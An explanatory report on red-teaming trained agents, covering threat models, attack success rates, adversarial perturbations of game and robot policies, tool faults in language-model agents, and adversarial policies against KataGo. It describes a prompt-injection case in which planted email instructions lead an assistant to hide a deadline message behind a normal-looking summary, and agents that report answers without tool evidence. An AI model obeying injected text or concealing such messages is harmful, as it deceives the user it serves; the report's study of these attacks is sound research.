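# Red-teaming trained AI agents with adversaries, and the limits of what it proves

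## What is red-teaming of a trained agent, and which questions can it answer?

Red-teaming a trained agent means searching for conditions under which it fails. The agent might be a program that plays Go, a controller that moves a robot's legs, or a language model that can open files and send messages for a user. Its behaviour was learned in training rather than programmed line by line, and the people who trained it usually cannot tell by inspecting it what it will do in a situation they have not tried. Ordinary testing samples the situations they expect, while a red team looks for, and often builds, situations in which the agent does badly.

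*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to American war games in which some military personnel played the enemy. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence the colour. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the first formal uses to the 1960s, but the practice is older than the term, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) begins its history with Prussian war games in the early nineteenth century. Computer security borrowed the term for people who break into an organisation's systems at its request, and AI developers borrowed it from there. Red-teaming a chatbot often means provoking it into hateful or dangerous replies, whereas red-teaming an agent is mostly concerned with what it does.

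### Policies, episodes and failures

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked the controllers of ANYmal, a four-legged walking robot. Each controller is a policy, a learned rule for turning an agent's observations into actions. In the simpler of the two controllers, the observations are the commanded speed, the direction of gravity, the motion of the body and the state of twelve joints, and the actions are target positions for those joints. An episode is one run of the robot from a starting condition, such as its initial pose, to an end. Shi and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the robot falls or if its base, which carries most of the weight and the sensors, hits something.

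The other example is an assistant that reads email, from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a public competition in attacking language-model agents. A user asks the assistant to check for urgent messages. The observations are text (the request and whatever the mail tool returns), the actions are tool calls and a written reply, and an episode is one request, however many tool calls it takes. One email in the inbox is a fake marketing message containing planted instructions. The assistant fails if it marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The summary still looks normal, so the user never learns of the deadline.

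Deciding whether the assistant failed is harder than recognising a fall. In most of the competition's scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a second judge scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. The attack had to score above 7 on each criterion. Dziemian and colleagues based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data, so what counts as a failure depends partly on their judgement.

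### The threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the adversary may change, what it may see and what counts as success. The adversary can be a person, a program or another trained agent. A reported failure means little without a threat model. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-newton push on a 50-kilogram robot, which would knock it over whatever its controller did and so reveal nothing about the controller. In their simplest experiment, they cap the push at 100 newtons along each axis. They also attack the estimate of the body's orientation, which does go wrong in the field, but not the joint sensors, because modern ones rarely make errors.

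For the email assistant, the attacker controls one slot in one outside source, sees the conversation leading up to it, knows which tool call would count as success, and gets a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues concede that this setup is generous to the attacker. A real attacker would, for instance, need some other way to learn the identifier of the email to hide.

What the adversary may see comes in three levels:

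- Black-box access covers only the target's outputs. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained adversaries this way: they could play against a simulated humanoid as often as they liked, with no view of the weights, the learned numbers inside its network.
- Grey-box access lets the adversary put any input it chooses through the target's network and read the result, still without the weights. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had this against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.
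- White-box access adds the weights and the internal activity.

The American standards agency NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" more loosely, for everything between minimal and full knowledge, including an attacker who has the weights but not the training data. NIST also explains that testing with more access than real attackers are likely to have is meant to show what a worst-case adversary could do.

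In both game studies, the target's policy stayed fixed while the adversary learned. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

### Search budgets and success rates

The search budget is how much effort the adversary may use, measured in attempts, computing time or training. It also belongs in the threat model, but reports often leave it vague. Wang and colleagues tracked it closely because, with an unlimited budget, an "attack" on a Go program could consist of training a better Go program, which would expose no particular weakness in the target.

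Red-teaming studies usually report an attack success rate, which can mean at least two things. Dziemian and colleagues count per attempt: 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3%, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts per scenario, as the share of test cases in which the agent completes the malicious goal. Converting one rate to the other requires more data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of web-browsing environments and found that 1.4% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with its newer safeguards on. If the attacker used all its attempts, it averaged about 1.4 successes per environment. That could mean it succeeded once in nearly every environment, or many times in a few and never in the rest.

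More attempts raise the per-scenario figure. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this to criticize a published comparison of two methods for getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. One method scored 0.89 with 392 attempts at each request, and the other scored 0.31 with one attempt. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 works is 98%.

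Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a benchmark in which an attacker succeeds against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Starting from 0.2%, the formula gives about 3% for 15 attempts. The published figure is lower, as expected if the successes are concentrated in a few easy scenarios, where extra attempts are partly wasted.

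An adversary that learns from its failures violates the independence assumption in the other direction. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a platform for testing language-model agents, which includes an automated attacker that revises its attack after each round. It reports that in the customer-management part of the platform, the attacker's success rate rose from about 37% on the first iteration to over 85% within three iterations and close to 100% after ten. A summary could have given any of these figures as the success rate.

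### What an adversary can change

An adversary can change four things: the target's observations, its surroundings or tools, the behaviour of other agents, and the text it reads.

Changing observations means corrupting the policy's input without changing the world itself. For example, the robot's body is level, but the orientation estimate shows a slight tilt, so the policy corrects for a tilt that isn't there.

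An attack on the agent's surroundings alters the physics but leaves the sensor readings accurate. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) sorts attacks first by whether they alter observations or dynamics, that is, how the world responds to an action. For the robot, an attack on the dynamics might be a shove to the base, or a force on the foot that imitates a slip. These attacks need a limit on their strength, because a hard enough shove defeats any controller. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same problem for training, where overly aggressive attacks can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from. An email assistant depends on its tools in much the same way, and a tester can make the mailbox search time out or return last week's results.

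Some adversaries can affect a target only through their own actions, not by altering its sensors or the physics of its environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that a pedestrian cannot add noise to a self-driving car's camera image or remove a building from it, but can walk into the road. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to act in a shared environment so that one particular target fails.

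Text is also a kind of observation, but it deserves separate treatment because a language-model agent receives instructions and data in the same form. An attacker therefore doesn't need to distort anything and can simply write a request. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that the agent reads. Dziemian and colleagues placed such instructions in product reviews, code comments, configuration files and the sidebars of web pages.

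Testers can combine these attacks. Shi and colleagues attacked their stronger controller with false orientation readings, awkward speed commands, and forces on the feet that imitate stumbling and slipping. They left the forces out of tests on the real robot because they could control them only in simulation.

### Three questions

People who quote a red-team result may have any of three questions in mind: whether a failure exists, how bad the worst case is, or how often the agent will fail in use.

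Notation from *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) helps to distinguish these questions. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails in an episode with conditions x, where x covers the starting position and, in this report, whatever the adversary does. It is a probability because the agent and its environment both behave partly at random. A failure exists if f(x) is above zero for some x that the threat model allows. The worst case, measured by the chance of failure, is the largest value that f(x) reaches. The failure rate in use is the average of f(x), with each x weighted by how often it will occur. We can therefore infer very little about the failure rate from the worst case alone.

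One reproduced failure is enough to show that an agent can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof", and it needs no statistics. The failure must be reproduced because the judge that flags failures can make mistakes. Suppose an attack really works in 0.5% of runs, and the judge catches every real success but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. The judge will then flag about 1.5% of all runs, and two out of three flags will be false. Repeating the flagged runs and reading their logs exposes most of these errors. The attack need not work every time; an attack that topples the robot in one run out of five still demonstrates a failure. A search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none.

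The best attack found gives only a lower bound on how badly an agent can do, because someone may later find a better attack on the same agent. In games, the worst case is defined precisely as exploitability, which is how much a best possible opponent could gain against a policy beyond what it would gain against perfect play. Researchers can compute this in small games, but Go has around 10^172 possible positions, so Wang and colleagues could only bound it from below by training adversaries and measuring how often they won. In one of their side experiments, an adversary played against a version of KataGo that searched very little. The adversary won 88% of its games when its own look-ahead simulated KataGo's replies in full, but only 15% when it used an approximation that took less computation. A tester who had only the approximation would have reported a lower bound of 15% instead of 88%.

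Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because their attackers knew more than real ones would. That seems right only in comparison with attackers who know less. More skilled attackers with the same information could succeed more often, and the researchers themselves note that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

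Worst-case strength can also mean the strength of the mildest attack that succeeds, which is how Shi and colleagues suggest using their method. The search then gives an upper bound instead of a lower one. If a push of a given size topples the robot, a gentler one may do so too, so the robot can safely withstand no more than the mildest push found. Under either definition, the search can make the robot look more robust than it is, and only a mathematical proof, called a certificate, can give the opposite bound.

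Deliberately hard tests mislead most easily about how often an agent will fail in use. Suppose an agent fails on 1 in 100,000 of the starting conditions it will meet, and an adversary finds one of them in 30 tries. Thirty random tries would have had about a 0.03% chance of hitting a failure, so the adversary is evidently good at finding them. But nobody could infer the failure rate from the 30 tries. The same adversary might need 30 tries against an agent that fails on 1 in 1,000 conditions, if those failures are hard to single out, or against one that fails on 1 in 10 million, if they stand out. Nobody could predict the 30 tries from the failure rate either. Random sampling would take about 100,000 tries on average to find a failure, but the adversary's search also depends on whether the failures share a recognisable feature (the robot starts with its legs crossed, say) or are scattered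 with no pattern to follow.

The example is close to a real case in which Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes, but their adversary needed a median of only 33 episodes to find a fall. To estimate the failure rate from the hard cases, they had to correct for how much more often the search picked each condition than ordinary use would have.

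Even that correction would not be enough for the email assistant, because how often it fails in use also depends on whether other people choose to attack it. Suppose 0.5% of attacks on the assistant succeed. A user who receives no hostile email will see no such failures, while one who receives 200 hostile messages has about a 63% chance of at least one, if the attempts are independent. Testing the assistant cannot show which user is typical, because that depends on how many attackers there are and whom they write to.

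## How do agents cope with noise, faulty tools and slightly altered inputs?

Position estimates drift, cameras pick up glare and web services time out, so an agent will encounter noise and broken tools even without an attacker. A tester can imitate these problems by drawing noise at random, or can search for the noise that does the most damage. The choice matters because an agent that copes well with random noise may fail completely under chosen noise of the same size.

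### How a small change flips an action

The simplest way to choose harmful noise is the fast gradient sign method, which researchers first used on image classifiers. Call the numbers that the policy observes x. The loss J is low when the policy puts nearly all its probability on the action it currently prefers, and it rises as that probability falls. The gradient of J shows, for each number in x, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The adversary moves every number by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

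η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the perturbation the adversary adds to x. The method treats the policy's preferred action as the right one, which is reasonable if the policy plays well.

A paddle controller for a game like Pong might observe h, the height of the ball above the paddle, and v, the speed at which the ball is falling. It computes the score 3h − 2v and moves the paddle up if the score is positive and down if it is negative. When h and v are both 0.3, the score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the paddle moves up. An adversary that can change each feature by at most ε = 0.1 lowers h to 0.2 and raises v to 0.4. The score becomes 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the paddle moves down.

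If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the action flips only when both directions match the adversary's choices, which happens one time in four. Milder random noise, with each error equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, flips it one time in twelve.

The gap between chosen and random noise widens with the number of features, because chosen changes all push the score the same way while random ones mostly cancel out. A typical Atari-playing policy takes as input the last four frames of the game at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the policy were linear and weighted every pixel equally, chosen noise would move the score 168 times as far as random noise typically does (168 is the square root of 28,224). Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide. But *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reports that gradient-sign noise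 was "orders of magnitude more effective" than random noise against a Pong agent.

### From altering every frame to planning an attack

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried the method on policies that play four Atari video games. They trained the policies with three algorithms, and all of them were vulnerable. In many cases, changing each pixel's brightness by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, far too little for a person to see, cut the score by half or more. Another version of the attack changed a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, the best such change drew a fake ball below the real one.

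Huang and colleagues also attacked the target without using its weights, by computing the noise on a different policy for the same game. This did less damage, especially when the two policies came from different training algorithms, but the score still fell significantly in most games.

An adversary that alters every frame wastes effort and is easier to notice. When the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, for example, a wrong move does no harm. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) therefore tested an adversary that attacked only when the policy strongly favoured one action over another. It attacked when the probability of the policy's most likely action exceeded that of its least likely action by at least a set threshold, and it added noise that pushed the policy towards the least likely one. Across five Atari games, attacking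 an average of 25% of time steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

Lin and colleagues also steered agents to a state chosen by the adversary. They trained a model to predict future video frames, used it to plan moves leading to that state, and computed noise that would make the agent take the first move. Then they planned again from wherever the agent ended up. For destinations less than 40 steps away, this worked more than 70% of the time in three of the games. It did worse in the other two, where random enemies made the predictions less accurate.

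Attacking when the policy has a strong preference is still a rule of thumb, because the adversary might do better to let the agent collect a small reward now if that leads to worse trouble later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, worked out what an ideal adversary would do. Suppose the true state is s, and the adversary can report any state ŝ from an allowed set B(s), such as all readings within the sensor's margin of error. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the action takes effect in s.

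Because the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary can treat the agent as part of its own surroundings. Its "action" is the choice of a false reading, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. That makes the attack a Markov decision process, the same kind of step-by-step decision problem that reinforcement learning solves for ordinary agents. The worst value to which the adversary can hold the agent, starting from state s, satisfies

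V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the agent takes action a after seeing ŝ, p gives the probability of each next state s′, R is the agent's reward, and γ discounts later rewards. The V(s′) on the right makes the adversary look ahead. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, starting from any guess for V, converges on the true worst case.

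That calculation is practical only when the states are few enough to list. For simulated robots, the researchers used approximate attacks and compared them with random noise of the same maximum size. These are the average rewards per episode:

| Simulated robot | No noise | Random noise | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
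| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random noise cut the hopper's reward by 8%, and the most damaging attack cut it by 77%. The humanoid scored higher with random noise than without it, though its scores without noise varied widely. In Pong, gradient-based noise of one brightness step in 255 made an agent that had won every point lose them all.

Even these attacks were not the worst possible, and only a mathematical proof could bound the worst case. In a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, without access to the target's gradients. It made two simulated runners run backwards, whereas earlier attacks had brought them to a halt.

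Brittle perception, where the network misreads an input that has barely changed, is clearly part of the problem, but Zhang and colleagues also built a case with no neural network. An agent crosses a small grid using a table that lists the best move for every cell. The table is perfect as long as the position readings are true, but an adversary that can misreport the agent's position by a single cell keeps it from the goal and repeatedly sends it into a trap. The agent has no way to check a reading, for instance by comparing it with where it was a moment earlier. A policy with memory did better on the same grid.

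More recent attacks use physical objects instead of altered pixels. They mostly target vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written command into robot movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a real robot put a bottle into a pot in 72% of 50 trials, but in 12% when researchers attacked it with an adversarial patch. Its success rate at moving a toy tiger between two bowls fell from 58% to 8%.

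An adversarial patch might make a robot fail simply because it is an unexpected object on the table. Testing a harmless patch as well helps control for this, much as random noise does for attacks on pixels. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the robot model OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of simulated trials with no patch, 39.5% with a harmless patch and 100% with a patch that the adversary had designed using the model's weights. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that an adversarial object lowered a robot's success rate by 14% to 19% even when it was visible to only one of the robot's cameras.

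### What language-model agents do with altered information

A language-model agent can fail without misreading anything. If someone has left an outdated figure in a policy document, the agent may read it perfectly and act on it. So instead of making tiny numerical changes, testers remove, add or falsify information. (Text in which an attacker plants instructions is a separate problem.)

In *AgentPerturb* (October 2026), Xu, Han and colleagues systematically altered the inputs given to agents. They changed one of four things: the user's request, the written procedure for the task, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool contract, which describes the available tools and how to call them. For each, they removed information, added redundant material or introduced an error, which gives twelve families of perturbation. They applied every family to 25 tasks from APEX-Agents,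 a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and to 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs across several software applications.

A language model wrote the alterations, and another checked that each one touched a single target, kept the goal and the right answer, left some way to succeed and still ran. If necessary information was missing, a simulated user would supply it when the agent asked. Ten models then attempted each task in its original form and in all twelve altered forms. These are their scores out of 100, before and after:

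| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 32.0 → 23.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 24.0 → 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 16.0 → 8.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 12.0 → 7.1 |
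| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 16.0 → 7.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 24.0 → 18.7 |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 25.0 → 18.4 |

Every model's score fell on both benchmarks, by an average of 22% of its original score on the first and 26% on the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best original score on APEX-Agents and also the largest drop there. The scores for individual models are somewhat uncertain because each model attempted each version of a task only once. On Toolathlon, a score of 16.0 means four successes in 25 attempts, so one lucky run adds four points.

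The most damaging changes differed between benchmarks. Among the five models with detailed results, redundant material and altered procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, leaving something out of the user's request did far more damage than any other change.

Success rates also don't measure how many extra tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) an agent uses to recover. When the model Hunyuan-3-High succeeded, it used 73% more tokens on average on altered tasks than on the originals. It also achieved 44% fewer successes per million tokens. The median successful run used almost the same number of tokens on both, so a few very long runs account for the higher average.

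Xu and colleagues then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user. It never suspected that someone had altered its inputs. The most common first error, made in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work.

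One case shows how agents pass along unverified information. The agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add by subtracting the purchased company's price multiple (4.5) from the buyer's (17.1) and multiplying the difference by annual earnings of $466 million. The right answer was $5,871.6 million. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from notes carried over from an earlier conversation, though it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent didn't look for the number or ask for it. Instead, it multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

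However, all 30 runs were failures by the model most affected on APEX-Agents. The sample leaves out runs in which the agent noticed the problem and recovered, so 27 out of 30 is not the rate at which agents overlook altered information. Some of the failures may also have been due to chance and would have occurred on another attempt at the original task.

### When the tools themselves fail

Testing with broken tools predates language-model agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to chaos engineering, which grew out of Netflix's practice of deliberately causing failures in its own running systems. To test an agent this way, the tester usually places a program between the agent and its tools to replace some of the tools' replies with errors or bad data.

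*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models handled tool faults on 400 tasks. The faults were either explicit, such as an error message, or silent, such as a correctly formatted reply with the wrong contents (a negative stock count, say). They were also either transient, so that a second try worked, or permanent, so that the agent had to find another route or stop. Even with a prompt that warned of possible tool failures, the models recovered on average from 81% of explicit transient faults but only about 28% of silent transient ones. For permanent faults, they recovered from 38% of explicit ones and about 18% of silent ones.

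The warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate under silent transient faults from 6% to 28%, compared with 77% when the tools worked. *AgentCheck* (2026) shows a similar divide between execution faults, where the agent can at least see from an error message that something has gone wrong, and bad data. On average, its agents passed 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests with various kinds of execution fault, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned bad data.

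Agents can recover poorly even from an explicit error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave six fairly small open models an error that was likely to clear by itself, such as a dropped connection. Five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. Part of the problem was how the software around the model presented the error. When the researchers restated it in a new message after the failed call, with a sentence of advice on what to do next, success on the explicit errors in Zhu's benchmark rose by 10 to 14 points. The change made no measurable difference on another benchmark that included silent corruption.

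Retrying can cause harm. A payment request may time out after the payment has gone through, and an agent that repeats the request will pay twice. A test that rewards persistence should therefore check whether repeating the action was safe.

### Could these perturbations ever happen?

Some of the altered inputs used to attack agents in research could not occur in practice. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving one of Huang's altered frames would erase a change of 0.001. Sensors don't produce gradient-sign noise by accident, and an attacker who could rewrite a robot's observations at every time step might find it easier to take over the motors. A developer could reasonably question whether such results apply to a product in use.

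The usual reply is that an unlikely attack can still reveal a weakness. If an invisible change reverses a policy's action, the action depends on details that should not matter, and more ordinary changes may disturb the same details. The patches on real robots partly support this, since they only need to come into a camera's view. But the hopper lost only 8% of its reward under random noise, so the objection is correct about performance under everyday noise.

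Tests of language-model agents can show more directly how agents cope with faults by copying real ones. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew their types of noise from logs of people using agents, then searched for the versions that did the most harm while leaving the task solvable. The alterations in *AgentPerturb* are less certain to be realistic, because the instructions for writing them call for plausibility but the final check covers only whether the task remains valid and solvable.

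For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected 57,240 discussion threads from the public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They used a language model to sort the threads by type of fault, then injected faults in the same proportions. About 71% of the injected faults were explicit errors. They ran two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks.

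The average score for completing a task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its original score than the smaller one. Most runs still finished, but with worse answers. In 6% of runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from its tools. In one of these runs, the agent converted a set of units from memory, and the judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for appropriate use of tools.

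Over 91% of the faults in Iannillo and colleagues' mix were permanent. They call the mix a stress profile because people are more likely to report a bug that persists than one that disappears. The threads where people report bugs also show only how common each fault is relative to the others, not how often a tool fails, so nobody can calculate a failure rate in use from the drop in score.

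## How can a weak opponent beat a much stronger trained agent?

A player who is bad at a game overall can still be the best opponent against one particular player. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best reply is to play paper every round. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average. Perfect play on both sides averages zero, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. But always playing paper is a much worse strategy than the agent's, because an opponent can win every round by playing scissors, which makes its exploitability 1.

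Many strong game-playing agents learn by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. This tends to remove any weakness that a copy can exploit, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit. Researchers therefore had some reason to hope that these agents would not have large weaknesses of this kind. But real training stops well short of convergence, and the agent has played only against opponents that learned the game the same way it did.

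### Turning a game into an ordinary learning problem

In self-play both sides keep changing, so a reply that works now may fail later in training. Freezing the target removes this difficulty for the adversary. Gleave and colleagues write the adversary's version of the game as

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(·|s)

Here s is the state of the game, a_α is the adversary's action and a_ν is the target's. The function T gives the probabilities of the next state once both have acted, and π_ν is the target's frozen policy. Averaging over what the target might do gives the chance of reaching each next state s′:

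T_α(s′|s, a_α) = Σ π_ν(a_ν|s) · T(s′|s, a_α, a_ν), summed over the target's actions a_ν

If a runner in a certain position swerves left 80% of the time, the adversary can treat that as a fact about the world, like the slope of the ground. The adversary therefore faces a Markov decision process with one decision-maker, as in Zhang and colleagues' attacks on observations. With only black-box access it cannot calculate T_α, but reinforcement learning doesn't require that, because the adversary can learn by playing many games and keeping what works.

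### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. It received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

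The clearest result came from a game called You Shall Not Pass, in which a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker, trained by self-play, won 47% of games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers masked the runner's view of its opponent, replacing the blocker's true position with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner won 99% of its games against the adversary but, as expected for a player that can't see its opponent, lost 78% against the normal blocker. So the adversary was winning through what the runner saw. An ideal reasoner never does worse, on average, with more information, because it can ignore what doesn't help, but the runner had not learned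 to ignore an opponent lying on the floor.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have had the same effect, using one that moved at random and another that exerted no control over its body. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in a sumo game. Activity inside the runner's network was about as unusual against the random opponent as against the adversary, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. The evidence was weaker in a penalty shootout, where these opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so some of the adversary's success there probably required no skill in finding weaknesses.

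The attack also had limits. In humanoid sumo, a player that falls loses, so the adversary could not lie down and learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of games, one target fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other targets, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents. It did poorly in a version with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions through which to influence the target's observations (15 instead of 24). Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

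The researchers then trained the runner further against the adversary that beat it. The adversary's win rate dropped to around 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. Training against a mixture of both opponents mostly avoided this, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, about ten points more than before. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had. The new adversaries used a different method, lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them, which suggests that the extra training had removed the original confusion.

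### Training an adversary for KataGo

Mediocre targets could explain these results, because nobody had shown that the simulated robots were good at football or sumo by any outside standard. Wang and colleagues therefore chose KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, as their target.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program can play from the network alone, but normally it also searches, trying out sequences of moves and using the network to judge the resulting positions. A "visit" is roughly one step of this search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they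 attacked plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search and becomes superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move.

The adversary's network was of the same general type as KataGo's but much smaller, and its weights started out random. The threat model ruled out starting from a copy of KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

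The adversary also searched ahead, but it ran KataGo's network on each imagined position to predict the reply, which is why it needed grey-box access. A program in self-play can use its own network for this because its opponent is a copy. Suppose a trap wins if the opponent ignores it and loses if the opponent answers it. If a sensible player would ignore it 5% of the time, a search that assumes a sensible opponent gives the trap a 5% chance of winning and rejects it. But if KataGo's network ignores it 90% of the time, the adversary's search gives it a 90% chance and plays it.

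A beginner that loses every game to a superhuman opponent has little to learn from, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, and the adversary started against an early, weaker one. Once it was winning more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. When it reached the strongest, the researchers increased KataGo's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072, usually doubling it at each step. KataGo's training method also helped. It trains the network to also predict things such as who will own each point on the board, which a player can learn even from a lost game.

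This procedure produced two quite different adversaries. Both attacked a 40-block network, the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. The "passing fix" in the table is a rule that Wang and colleagues added to stop the first attack.

| Attack | Target | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | Original | No search | 99.9% | 0.13% |
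| Cyclic | With passing fix | No search | 100% | 14% |
| Cyclic | With passing fix | 4,096 | 95.7% | 14% |
| Cyclic | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 14% |
| Cyclic | Original | 1 million | 82% | 14% |
| Cyclic | Original | 10 million | 72% | 14% |

The last two rows come from 50 games each, so the true win rate behind the 72% could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The attack can also work with less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. An earlier version of the cyclic adversary, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of games against the fixed program at 4,096 visits.

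### Did the passing attack only exploit a scoring rule?

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The passing adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters stones across the areas that KataGo controls. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game is scored. Under the rules used, an area counts as territory only if a single colour borders it, so the scattered stones cancel most of KataGo's points.

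Two human players would instead agree that the stray stones could not avoid capture, take them off the board and award KataGo an enormous win. The adversary may therefore seem to have found a quirk in the scoring rather than a weakness in KataGo's play.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was configured to use. Its network receives the rules as part of its input, and it had trained on this rule set at least as often as on any other. The researchers had switched off optional features that make KataGo play more like a human near the end of a game. Its evaluations of these positions were also badly wrong. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

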